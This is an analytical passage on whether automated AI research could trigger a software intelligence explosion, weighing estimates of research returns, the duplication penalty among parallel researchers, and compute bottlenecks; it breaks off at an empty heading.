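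*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report from the research group Forethought, illustrates the threshold with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. One researcher takes two months to write the two papers needed to double the software's efficiency, after which the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers and 1.5 months, later ones are faster still, and infinitely many doublings fit within eight months. If each takes three times as many papers, the second doubling takes three months and the third takes 4.5. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

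Progress could still be fast for a while if r is below 1. In another of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year. Companies would also keep buying chips, so an explosion could still happen by other routes even if the software-only condition isn't met.

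### Estimates from past progress

We can estimate r from the period when people did the research by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research input. The result is also the number of times software doubles each time research input doubles.

Much of the later work draws on *Estimating Idea Production*, a 2024 survey of methods by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho. It estimates r at 0.83 for computer chess, with a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 1.12. For image recognition, Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. It compared the growth in the number of researchers with the fall in the computing power needed to train a model to a given accuracy, which halved about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Forethought also reports Epoch AI's central estimates of 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs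 that solve logic puzzles. Forethought concludes that r for AI software is probably above 1.

Ho and Whitfill (2025) measured research input by the number of published papers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists their central estimates as 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Paper counts are a poor measure of the effort behind language models, because developers use ideas from other fields and from unpublished work at AI companies.

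Two papers from autumn 2026 use company data instead. Cunningham and colleagues take r to be about 1, because algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year while research staff and computing power for experiments have also tripled. *Efficiency vs Capability* estimates r at 1.07. Its main evidence on software is that the computing power needed to *run* a model at a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. It focuses on this measure because it determines how many AI researchers a chip can support. The paper combines this figure with three lower estimates based on training to get efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading companies grew almost 2.4-fold.

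These results are sensitive to the estimate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. With research input tripling each year, the lowest estimate would give an r of 0.37 and the highest an r of 2.1.

Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4 for image recognition and adjust it five times. They double it to 2.8 because developers can use more efficient training to make models smarter as well as cheaper, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then reduce it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy gains by moving to larger computers, and to 1.2 because returns are likely to decline by 2030. Their final range is 0.4 to 3.6. Most of the adjustments are judgments, and together they affect the result more than the initial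 measurement does.

### How much fixed computing power lowers the estimates

Most of these estimates credit researchers with all the progress, although the computing power they used for experiments also grew quickly. On a fixed stock of chips, that computing power would stop growing and, like land in production, would be an input that nobody can accumulate. Only AI labor could grow, so the automated share of research, f, would be below 1 even with no people involved. The loop gain would be r f instead of r.

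Ho and Whitfill put computing at about two thirds of spending on AI research, which leaves AI labor with an f of one third. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar estimate, that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. At that value of f, growth explodes only if r is above 3. The last column of the table shows each estimate after this adjustment. The ranges are 90% or 95% intervals.

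| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range | Loop gain if f is one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 0.28 |
| Image recognition (Epoch AI) | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | 0.47 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.42 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.63 |
| Company inputs (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.0 | – | 0.33 |
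| Cost of running and training models (*Efficiency vs Capability*) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.36 |

After the adjustment, every central estimate is well below 1, and only the top of the range for language models exceeds 1, at 1.07. Even if f were one half, every central estimate in the table would be below 1.

Davidson and Houlden make a much smaller adjustment for fixed computing power, from 4 to 3. They argue that the most informative experiments are about as large as the training run for a leading model. Leading models have grown along with the stock of chips, so researchers have not been able to run more of these experiments than before, yet software kept improving. This argument is reasonable but fits poorly with their own simulations, in which labor accounts for only half of software progress. If they had halved the estimate at this step instead of reducing it by a quarter, their later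 adjustments would have brought it to about 0.8 instead of 1.2.

Interviews with AI researchers for the *AI 2027* forecast suggest an adjustment between these two. The researchers thought they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power, which implies that 1% less computing power slows progress by about 0.22%. If λ is 0.6, computing's share of research is 37%, and r would have to be above 1.6.

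A fixed stock of chips could also reduce r. *Efficiency vs Capability* draws on a study that retrained older kinds of AI models with and without particular innovations. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefits depend on scale. A factor of 2.6, or about 9% a year, was independent of scale. If that were the only kind of progress left, r would be about 0.1. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large computers because they expected to have larger computers. With a fixed stock, researchers would look for other methods.

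### When experiments and researchers are complements

The adjustment from r to r f assumes that computing power keeps a constant share in research however scarce it becomes relative to AI labor. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the condition for other cases. The condition depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor in research.

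| Computing power and labor are | Growth explodes if |
|---|---|
| substitutes (σ above 1) | r > 1 |
| in between (σ = 1) | r f > 1 |
| complements (σ below 1) | β < 0 |

If computing power and AI researchers are substitutes, the researchers can make up for a lack of computing power by choosing and designing experiments more carefully, so the original condition applies. If they are complements, experiments eventually limit research however many AI researchers there are. For example, if computing starts with a share of two thirds and σ is one half, even infinite AI labor raises research input by only 50%. With complements, progress could keep accelerating only if β were negative, so that each discovery made the next proportional improvement easier. Whitfill and Wu note that a constant number of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion, and they consider a negative β fairly implausible.

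The estimate of σ uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. A company that minimizes its costs will use more computing power per employee when computing becomes cheaper relative to wages, and σ can be estimated from the size of that response. Computing became much cheaper, and the companies increased their use of it so much that labor's share of spending fell. This gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ, well within the range where computing and labor are substitutes.

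The result reverses if the relevant input is the number of experiments run at close to the size of a leading model. Leading models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, which suggests that they had no good alternative. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. An elasticity cannot be negative in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make experiments and labor perfect complements.

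The data are too weak to decide between the two. They consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also lacked figures for research computing, so they set it at one third of training computing for every company and year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which they warn could make the second estimate badly wrong. A later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that in 2024 OpenAI used nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs, rather than a third as much.

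Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, which Forethought sees as a way around the bottleneck. Whether this works depends on which experiments researchers need. If they can learn from models of today's ability, doubling efficiency lets them run twice as many experiments on the same chips. If they need models as large as the latest one, better software improves the experiment and the final training run equally, and the number of experiments stays the same.

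### The elasticity test

Cunningham and colleagues' test, described earlier, does not require a formula for how people, AI and computing power combine. Its threshold is a 15% gain in research effort per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with a recent gain of roughly 9%. That threshold assumes an r of 1.

The comparison depends heavily on r. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest of the estimates above, r is 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. If they improve 2.5-fold a year, the estimate for the largest scale, the required gain is 18%.

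The 9% figure is doubtful. It comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. Such studies also measure how much AI helps compared with having no AI, but the test requires knowing how much a slight improvement in AI would help. And they usually cover human tasks such as coding, which are only part of research.

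Another method in the paper gives a more skeptical answer. An AI company can get more AI labor by running more copies or by making each copy more capable. Older estimates of this trade-off imply that one more point on the index is worth 15% to 30% more copies. The effect on research as a whole is this percentage times the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, so even at 30%, that share would have to be at least half to pass the 15% threshold. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. It is probably rising quickly, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

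### Efficiency and capability

The models so far treat better AI as equivalent to more AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability* objects that no number of first-year computer science students can replace an outstanding researcher. In its model, a 1% improvement in AI technology raises the amount of AI labor per chip by η% and reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do by μ%. With σ again the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and below 1, growth explodes only if both of these hold:

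r η > 1 and r μ/(1−σ) > 1

Efficiency alone is not enough, because the tasks left to people set the ceiling described earlier. If only capability improves fast enough, AI can attempt more and more tasks, but a nearly fixed amount of AI labor has to cover them all. A heavier parallelization penalty makes both conditions harder to meet, because λ enters both through r.

The estimate of 1.07 is for the efficiency condition. For capability, the paper uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and the paper attributes 46% of this growth to software. In METR's set of tasks, each doubling covers about 60% of the remaining work. Together these figures give capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60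 to 8.22.

Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations that draw the inputs from their plausible ranges. Only the efficiency condition fails in 37%, only the capability condition fails in 7%, and both fail in the remaining 7%. The paper warns against reading the 49% as a probability. A clearer result is that efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations, so better data on efficiency would help most in determining whether both conditions hold.

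The model leaves out computing power for experiments. Including it could lower the efficiency returns to about a third of their estimated value. The estimate of capability returns may also be too high. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that even an AI with an infinite time horizon would only be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task tested. It could still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

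### What company data show about r

Two reports from November 2026 show that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI helped with the research. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

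Neither result is an estimate of r. With any λ above zero, a large enough rise in research input would double the pace of progress, even in a model where r is 0.5. To estimate r, we would also need to know how much research input had grown, and whether the faster pace would last on a fixed stock of chips as ideas became harder to find. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI's figure describes how much of the work AI can do, which is evidence about capability but not about how quickly research gets harder. OpenAI's September figure of 3.1 workdays of AI agent activity for each human workday has the same limitation, and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that it does not measure effective research labor or r.

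### How λ sets the pace

Suppose r is above 1 and software initially grows at the rate g. Solving the equation for S gives the time until software becomes infinitely efficient:

T = 1/((λ − β) g) = 1/(λ (1 − 1/r) g)

For a given r, T is inversely proportional to λ. The table uses r = 1.2 and g = 1 per year, so software doubles every 8.3 months. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of the doubling time for the efficiency of training language models.

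| | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty exponent β | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Time to explosion with no initial jump | 20 years | 6.7 years |
| Speed-up from a thousandfold rise in researchers | 8-fold | 500-fold |
| Time to explosion after that rise | 2.5 years | 5 days |

The initial jump increases the difference in timing from threefold to almost 200-fold. Two forecasters who agree that r is 1.2 could therefore disagree about whether society would have years or less than a week to respond.

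Davidson and Houlden expect a less extreme jump. In their scenario, AI replaces each human researcher with 30 copies that each think 30 times as fast. They apply the parallelization penalty to the number of copies but not to their speed, because thinking faster does not make researchers interfere with each other's work. With a λ of 0.6 and an f of one half, the extra copies speed up progress 2.8-fold and the faster thinking 5.5-fold, for a total of 15-fold. The total would be 9-fold with a λ of 0.3 and 25-fold with a λ of 0.9. The penalty matters much less here than in the table because it applies to only one of the two 30-fold increases.

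Based on surveys and other evidence, they chose a more cautious median of 8-fold, with a range of 2 to 32. Their simulations also limit how good software can get, and r declines steadily to zero as software approaches that limit. With chips fixed, they estimate a chance of about 60% that software alone compresses at least three years of recent AI progress into one year, and about 20% that it compresses ten.

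Most of the speed in a typical simulation comes from the initial jump, which makes every doubling of software eight times as fast. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after software has covered only a sixth of the distance to its limit, counted in doublings. With the median values, a doubling at that point takes at most about a quarter less time than the first one did. Software could therefore make several years of progress in one year even if r were slightly below 1 from the start.

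Chance can also affect when growth explodes. Li and colleagues replace smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random times, more often as software gets better. Growth still explodes with certainty if r is above 1 and never does otherwise. For illustration, they use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, taken from Chan and colleagues. If software initially doubles every 4.5 months, the formula for smooth progress gives an explosion after 16.65 months. In the random model, if each improvement doubles software, the explosion comes after 19 months on average, with a 90% chance of it falling between about 10 and 32 months.

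A λ of 1.40 is the opposite of a parallelization penalty, because it means doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of discovery 2.6-fold. If r stays at 1.39 but λ falls to 0.6, the smooth model explodes after 39 months instead of 16.65.

A heavier penalty would also make an explosion harder to recognize. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an ideal observer must see to tell accelerating progress from steady progress with 5% error. If each improvement doubles software, their approximate formula gives about 8 improvements with a λ of 1.40 and about 13 with a λ of 0.6. On average, the observer would wait 17 of the 19 months in the first case and 32 of the 41 months in the second. Real observers would need longer, since they see papers and product releases rather than a clean record of each improvement.

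### The length of each round

These dates assume that better software starts to help with research at once. But each round of improvement takes time, and an infinite explosion would need infinitely many rounds in a finite period. Forethought's 2026 paper works out how quickly the rounds would have to shorten. If the first takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into four years. If instead the second takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on, the total time grows without limit, so software stays finite at every date, however much each round improves it.

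The time that software takes to double can be misleading. If every round of improvement takes three months but achieves more than the last, the doubling time falls toward zero. This would look like the acceleration that the standard equation predicts, but software would never become infinitely efficient.

Forethought thinks it very likely that rounds of improvement have some minimum length. Changing the tools around a model can take seconds, designing a better training process takes months, and developing a new generation of chipmaking equipment takes decades. The fastest rounds change only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so their gains would probably run out if nothing else improved. Growth might then accelerate while rounds get shorter, continue at a high but steady rate once they reach their minimum length, and slow down as software approaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden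 also simulate a version in which developers use part of each software improvement to shorten training runs. Their main conclusion, that three years of progress in one year is likely but ten is not, stays the same.

A minimum time for each improvement also reduces the advantage of a light parallelization penalty. After the thousandfold rise in researchers, software would double every month with a λ of 0.3 and every 12 hours with the lighter penalty, a λ of 0.9. If each improvement required a three-month training run, growth would fall short of the path in the table in both cases, but by much more with a λ of 0.9.

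Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a fixed delay between an improvement and its effect on research. Any delay prevents software from becoming infinitely efficient at a finite date. If r is above 1, the growth rate still keeps rising, and in the long run it is multiplied by r during each delay. With an r of 1.2 and a delay of three months, the growth rate would eventually double about once a year. That long-run pace depends on λ only through r, so for a given r, λ affects only how soon the economy reaches it.

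## How large the penalty is in the data

Economists can measure r fairly well from past growth, but can hardly measure λ. An economy with a heavy parallelization penalty can have the same growth record as one where research runs perfectly in parallel but ideas get harder to find more quickly. To estimate λ by itself, economists need sudden changes in research, or comparisons between firms or countries, and their estimates range from 0.1 to 0.85.

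### What steady growth reveals

On a steady path, technology grows r times as fast as research input, so

r = λ/β = g_A/g_R

where g_R is the growth rate of research input. Both growth rates are in the historical record, but they determine only the ratio of λ to β.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the most widely used measurement. It measures research input by dividing American investment in intellectual property by the earnings of college-educated men, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Most of this investment is research and development (R&D), but it also includes software, books, music and films. In the 2017 working-paper version, research input grew 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 4.3% a year. Technology grew about 1.5% a year, measured as the output growth that extra capital and labor do not explain.

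Dividing 1.5 by 4.3 gives an r of 0.35. But the growth rate of technology fell by somewhat less than half over the period. Bloom and colleagues count this slowdown as further evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, and counting it lowers r to 0.29. Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.32, which comes from the published version.

To get β from r, we have to choose a λ. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, so an r of 0.32 means a β of 3.1. If λ is 0.5, the same data give the same r but a β of 1.6. In a similar check in an appendix to the working paper, lowering λ from 1 to 0.75 slows the fall in research productivity (growth per researcher) from 5.3% to 4.1% a year. This lowers β from 3.4 to 2.6 but leaves r close to 0.29.

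Bloom and colleagues give several reasons for setting λ to 1. Their measure of research input already gives less weight to less talented researchers, who earn less. A lower λ would make the decline in research productivity smaller without reversing it. Duplication may also matter less when research expands over decades than when it doubles in a year. Economists disagree on the value of λ, and some have suggested that it could exceed 1 because researchers benefit from a larger network of colleagues.

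The same method gives very different values of r in different fields. The four-sector model uses an r of about 5 for computer chips, but the value could be anywhere from 2.6 to 7.3, depending on which companies' research is counted. For corn, soybean and wheat yields, r is between 0.14 and 0.27.

### Counting the penalty twice

The measured r of 0.32 already includes the penalty for duplicated work, because the human researchers behind the measurement duplicated each other's work, which is part of the reason technology grew as slowly as it did. Halving r to account for duplication would count the penalty twice, and would wrongly raise the capital share needed for an explosion with fully automated research from 0.68 to 0.84. If we learn that the human researchers' λ was 0.5 instead of 1, we should lower β from 3.1 to 1.6 and leave r unchanged.

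The main forecasts avoid this mistake. Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.32 in their condition without discounting it further. Davidson and Houlden make several adjustments to their r for software, but none for parallel work. They correctly apply λ only to the sudden jump in the number of researchers.

Reducing r makes sense if AI researchers suffer a heavier penalty than human researchers did, because λ then falls while β stays the same. In the four-sector model, halving λ in software and hardware research raises the automation threshold from 13% to 22%, but only if λ is lower for AI than it was for people. Lowering the estimate of λ for past human researchers would leave the threshold at 13%.

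The opposite mistake is to discount past growth in the number of researchers for duplication, but not future growth. Suppose the efficiency of AI software and the number of human researchers have both doubled, so r is 1. If λ is 0.7, the doubled workforce achieves as much as the original would working 1.6 times as fast, which is 0.7 of a doubling. Dividing the one doubling in software efficiency by 0.7 gives 1.4, which is 1/β, not r. This is the right number if better software makes each AI researcher think faster, because extra speed carries no duplication penalty. If better software means more copies, r is still 1 and growth does not explode.

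### What could separate λ from β

When growth is not steady, its rate changes as follows:

growth rate of g_A = λ g_R − β g_A

If research input suddenly jumps, λ determines how much the pace of discovery rises at first, and β determines how quickly the gain fades. The table shows what would happen if the number of researchers rose by 50% at once and then kept growing at its old rate of 4.3% a year. In every row r is 0.32, so technology ends up 14% higher than it would have been without the jump.

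| λ | β | Immediate rise in the pace of discovery | Years until half of the rise has faded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.1 | 50% | 12 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 22% | 28 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 8% | 76 |

These paths are hard to tell apart in national data, where such a jump in research is rare. American research has grown fairly smoothly, and the growth rate of technology varies for many other reasons. With technology growing at 1.4% a year, the difference between a λ of 0.5 and a λ of 0.2 is only 0.2 percentage points of annual growth, even after a 50% jump in research.

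Estimating λ from a single episode can be misleading. According to Bloom and colleagues, technology growth rebounded in the 1990s by even more than research increased. If more research had caused the entire rebound, λ would have to be above 1. But research input kept rising in the 2000s, and research productivity fell again.

Estimating λ from changes over time has two further problems. Discoveries can take years to raise productivity, so it is unclear which year's research to compare with which year's growth. Companies and governments also spend more on research when they expect it to succeed. Research and discovery then rise together even if the extra researchers contributed little, which makes the estimate of λ too high.

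Research spending varies much more across firms and countries than within one economy from year to year. But the parallelization penalty concerns what happens when everyone's research grows together. If a company doubles its laboratory and beats a competitor to a patent, its patent count rises although the world has gained nothing. Comparing companies would then overstate λ. It could also understate λ, because it misses the discoveries that other companies make using the first one's research.

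### Estimates of λ

Most direct estimates measure new ideas by counting patents. Besiroglu and colleagues surveyed this literature to choose values for their own model. The table groups the results by type of data. A dash means the studies did not estimate β.

| Data | λ | β |
|---|---|---|
| American patents and R&D | 0.12 to 0.56 | – |
| Patents in rich countries | 0.20 to 0.85 | −0.19 to 0.98 |
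| National data for the United States and Germany | 0.10 to 0.48 | 0.17 to 0.90 |
| Long-run statistical relation between research and ideas | 0.21 | −0.44 |

Almost all of these estimates imply a considerable penalty. Doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of discovery by only 15% if λ is 0.2, and by 80% if λ is 0.85. The estimates of β are even further from Bloom and colleagues' 3.1. All of them are below 1, and some are negative.

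Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined estimates of λ from many studies and found an average of around 0.2. Estimates are higher in studies that measure research by the number of workers, account for links between countries, or use instrumental variables, a method that tries to isolate changes in research that have an outside cause. Estimates are lower in studies that cover only rich countries, which matters for AI because most AI research takes place there.

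The estimates also show some sign of publication bias, which arises when journals prefer certain results. If journals prefer clear positive effects, the true average is below 0.2. But errors in measuring research input usually push estimates of λ toward zero. The average is therefore weak evidence that λ is exactly 0.2, though most of the studies suggest it is well below 1.

*Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (1998), by Charles Jones and John Williams, estimates how much society gains from research spending. Their *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2000) does not measure λ, but tries a range of values for it in a growth model to find out whether companies do too much or too little research. It concludes that companies usually do too little, except in an economy with severe duplication and high interest rates. A λ of 0.2 could put the economy in this exceptional case, and governments should then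 tax research instead of subsidizing it.

### Why the lighter penalty does not give the explosion

*Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018), the companion to the meta-analysis of λ, covers φ, which equals 1 − β. It finds an average φ slightly below 1, so β is small and positive. In an earlier working paper, *The Production of Knowledge*, the confidence interval for φ extends above 1, so β could also be zero or negative. When β is this close to zero, small errors in it have large effects on r. With λ at 0.2, r is 1 if β is 0.2, but 4 if β is 0.05.

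Erdil and Besiroglu take a λ of 0.2 and a φ of 0.8 from these two meta-analyses, but use them only to argue that population growth limited how fast past economies could grow. For AI, they rely on the r of 0.32. This conflicts with the meta-analytic values, which imply an r of 1, but the conflict is easy to miss because φ stands for β in one part of the paper and for 1 − β in the other. With fully automated research and today's capital share of 0.4, an r of 1 would give a loop gain of 1.67 and explosive growth, while an r of 0.32 would give a loop gain of 0.53 and a steady growth rate.

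The evidence with the *heavier* parallelization penalty is therefore the evidence that implies explosive growth. To show why, the table gives the loop gain for each combination of λ and β, assuming fully automated research and a capital share of 0.4.

| | β = 0.2 | β = 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 8.3 | 0.53 |
| λ = 0.2 | 1.67 | 0.11 |

Growth explodes in both rows if β is 0.2, and in neither if β is 3.1. The choice between these two values of λ makes no difference to the outcome, although λ varies fivefold. (The loop gain of 0.11 also counts the penalty twice, because the β of 3.1 comes from assuming that λ is 1.)

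Estimates of β conflict partly because they use different units. Most of the studies behind the meta-analyses count patents, while Bloom and colleagues measure productivity. If 1% more patents raise productivity by less than 1%, productivity grows more slowly than the stock of patents. This lowers r and raises β, but it doesn't affect λ, because doubling the number of researchers changes the pace of patenting and the pace of productivity growth in the same proportion. For example, if 1% more patents raise productivity by 0.32%, an r of 1 for patents becomes an r of 0.32 for productivity.

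Neves and Sequeira provide some support for this explanation. They find a lower φ, and so a higher β, in studies that measure existing knowledge by something other than the stock of patents. A in the growth model multiplies output, so the relevant β is the one for productivity. An r of 1 based on patent counts is therefore too high unless productivity rises in proportion to the number of patents.

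The American growth record is also hard to reconcile with the meta-analytic values. If λ and β were both 0.2, research input growing at 4.3% a year would have raised technology growth from 1.5% to about 2.2% over seven decades. Instead, technology growth fell by somewhat less than half. Something unrelated to research may have caused part of the decline, but it would also have had to offset the predicted rise.

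For AI's effect on the whole economy, an r near 0.32 is therefore better supported than an r of 1. Research on chips or AI software can still have a much higher r.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Even the conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find is disputed. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) argue in *The Rising Returns to R&D* that American research has become more effective. They use confidential Census data on manufacturing firms from 1976 to 2018, from a survey that reaches roughly 40,000 businesses a year in its later years. They calculate each firm's stock of R&D by adding up its past spending and subtracting a share each year for obsolete knowledge. They then estimate how much a firm's productivity rises when its stock is 1% larger.

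This elasticity has risen substantially since 1976. The return on an extra dollar of R&D has doubled since the 1970s, whether we assume that 10% or 30% of the R&D stock becomes obsolete each year. Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity within firms falls by around 10% a year and is declining in more than 85% of their sample. Ando and colleagues point out that managers should have noticed a decline of that size and cut their research budgets, but real spending on R&D has kept growing.

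The working paper suggests an answer to the point about managers. Demand for better chips has grown so fast that semiconductor companies gain from doing more research even though each improvement takes more researchers. Companies can therefore spend more on research while its productivity falls, as long as the market for the results grows fast enough.

The two findings about firms are also compatible, because they concern different quantities. Suppose a firm's R&D grows 5% a year and each 1% increase in R&D raises its productivity by 0.1% (an elasticity of 0.1). R&D then adds 0.5% a year to the firm's productivity. Sustaining that growth requires 5% more research every year, so growth per researcher falls by 5% a year. If the elasticity doubles over 40 years, growth per researcher still falls by about 3% a year.

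The elasticity corresponds to r for a single firm. If r had also risen for the whole economy, growth should have accelerated, but it did not. Ando and colleagues attribute the difference to competition. Research that helps one firm makes its competitors' products obsolete sooner, as when Apple and Google's smartphones led Nokia to abandon its own. They conclude that faster obsolescence reduces R&D's contribution to productivity growth. The return to each firm can therefore be high even when r is low for the economy.

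If this explanation is right, part of the loss that Bloom and colleagues attribute to harder ideas may come from researchers undoing the value of each other's work. This happens more often when more researchers work at once, so it is a kind of parallelization penalty. λ and β would then both be lower than Bloom and colleagues assume, while r would still be 0.32. In the growth models, AI research would produce a smaller initial surge, but its effects would fade more slowly.

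Two other challenges separate discovery from its commercial use. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* tracks the patents of all American firms over 45 years and finds that patents per unit of R&D have risen. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. Neither argument implies a higher r for the economy as a whole, because a patent that does not improve productivity adds nothing to A. But if companies struggle to turn inventions into products, AI that only produces more inventions would help less than AI that also helps bring them to market.

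### The values that forecasters assume

There is no firm estimate of λ, so forecasters choose a value by judgment. Davidson's 2023 model of the transition to advanced AI, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, uses 0.7, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.75. After their survey, Besiroglu and colleagues settled on 0.4 for the contribution of scientists. The lowest value in common use is 0.2, the average from Sequeira and Neves.

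These choices have very different implications for large numbers of researchers. The table shows how much faster one researcher would have to work to match a thousand researchers working in parallel, if λ were constant over the whole range.

| λ | One researcher would have to work |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 178 times faster |
| 0.7 | 126 times faster |
| 0.4 | 16 times faster |
| 0.2 | 4 times faster |

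A λ of 0.4 implies that a thousand scientists achieve only as much as one scientist working 16 times faster. One objection is that 16 seems much too low. Few research directors would trade the thousand for the one, because a thousand people can cover many specialties and run many experiments at once. The objection is even stronger against a λ of 0.2, where the single scientist would need to be only four times faster.

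But this comparison starts from a single researcher, while the estimates come from firms and countries that already employ many. Adding researchers there is likely to cause more duplication. Suppose λ is 1 between one and ten researchers, 0.7 between ten and a hundred, and 0.4 between a hundred and a thousand. A thousand researchers would then do as much as one working 126 times as fast, just as with a constant λ of 0.7. Yet going from a hundred researchers to a thousand would make research only 2.5 times as fast. So a λ of 0.4 can be right for adding AI researchers to a large field, even though it gives absurd results for a field that starts with one person.

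## Whether estimates from human researchers apply to AI

Nearly all the models assume that λ is the same for AI and human researchers. If λ differs, r changes in the same proportion. With an r of 0.32, fully automated research and a capital share of 0.4, growth settles at a steady rate, but it would explode if λ were more than 1.9 times as high for AI as for people. An r of 1.2 for AI software would allow an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, but not if λ were 17% lower for AI.

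### Falling quality among human researchers

As research expands, employers may have to hire people who are less good at it. Ekerdt and Wu argue in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (2024) that this explains a large part of the measured fall in research productivity. The share of American workers with a college degree rose from about 10% in 1960 to 37% in 2017. If the most able people were already going to college in 1960, the graduates who became researchers in later years were less able on average.

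Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from pay, using census data and a national survey that asks graduates whether research is their main activity. Graduates' earnings became more unequal as college expanded, which fits an influx of less able graduates. Researchers who left for other work also earned about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of doing research are less able than the average researcher. They then build a model in which people choose whether to attend college and whether to do research, and find the distribution of ability that best reproduces these patterns. In the model, average researcher ability falls by 49% between 1960 and 2017. In a July 2026 update, they put the fall at 52.6% by 2021.

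The number of researchers grew by 2.6% a year, but their average ability fell by about 1.2% a year, so ability-adjusted research input grew by 1.4% a year. If technology grew by 1.5% a year and λ is 1, adjusting for ability lowers β from 1.72 to 0.93, raises r from 0.58 to 1.08, and makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high.

The corrected r is the one that applies to AI, because the millionth copy of a model is as able as the first. With fully automated research and a capital share of 0.4, the correction raises the loop gain from 0.97, just below the threshold, to 1.8, well above it.

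The same correction has a smaller effect on the r of 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues, who partly adjust for ability by dividing research spending by graduates' earnings. But in Ekerdt and Wu's model, researchers' ability falls mainly because the ability of all graduates falls. This lowers graduates' earnings too, so dividing by them leaves that decline out of the measure of research input. Subtracting 1.2 percentage points from Bloom and colleagues' 4.3% growth in research input would raise r to about 0.44 and the loop gain from 0.53 to 0.74, still below the threshold.

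Falling researcher quality is different from a parallelization penalty. In slides from January 2025, Ekerdt and Wu explain that it depends on the share of workers who do research, whereas λ concerns the number of researchers. If the population and the research workforce grow at the same rate, average ability stays constant but duplication continues. The two effects are easy to confuse in a study that only counts researchers. Over this period, 1% more researchers meant only about 0.54% more ability-adjusted research, so such a study could find a λ of 0.54 even if equally able researchers worked perfectly in parallel. Some low estimates of λ for people may therefore exaggerate the penalty for AI.

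The estimate attributes the entire increase in graduates' earnings inequality to ability. If other factors contributed, ability fell by less. Patent data provide some separate evidence of a decline. Inventors who first patented in the 2010s received a little over 40% fewer citations early in their careers than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for general trends. But Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that later inventors may have had more to learn before they could contribute.

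### Sharing and loyalty

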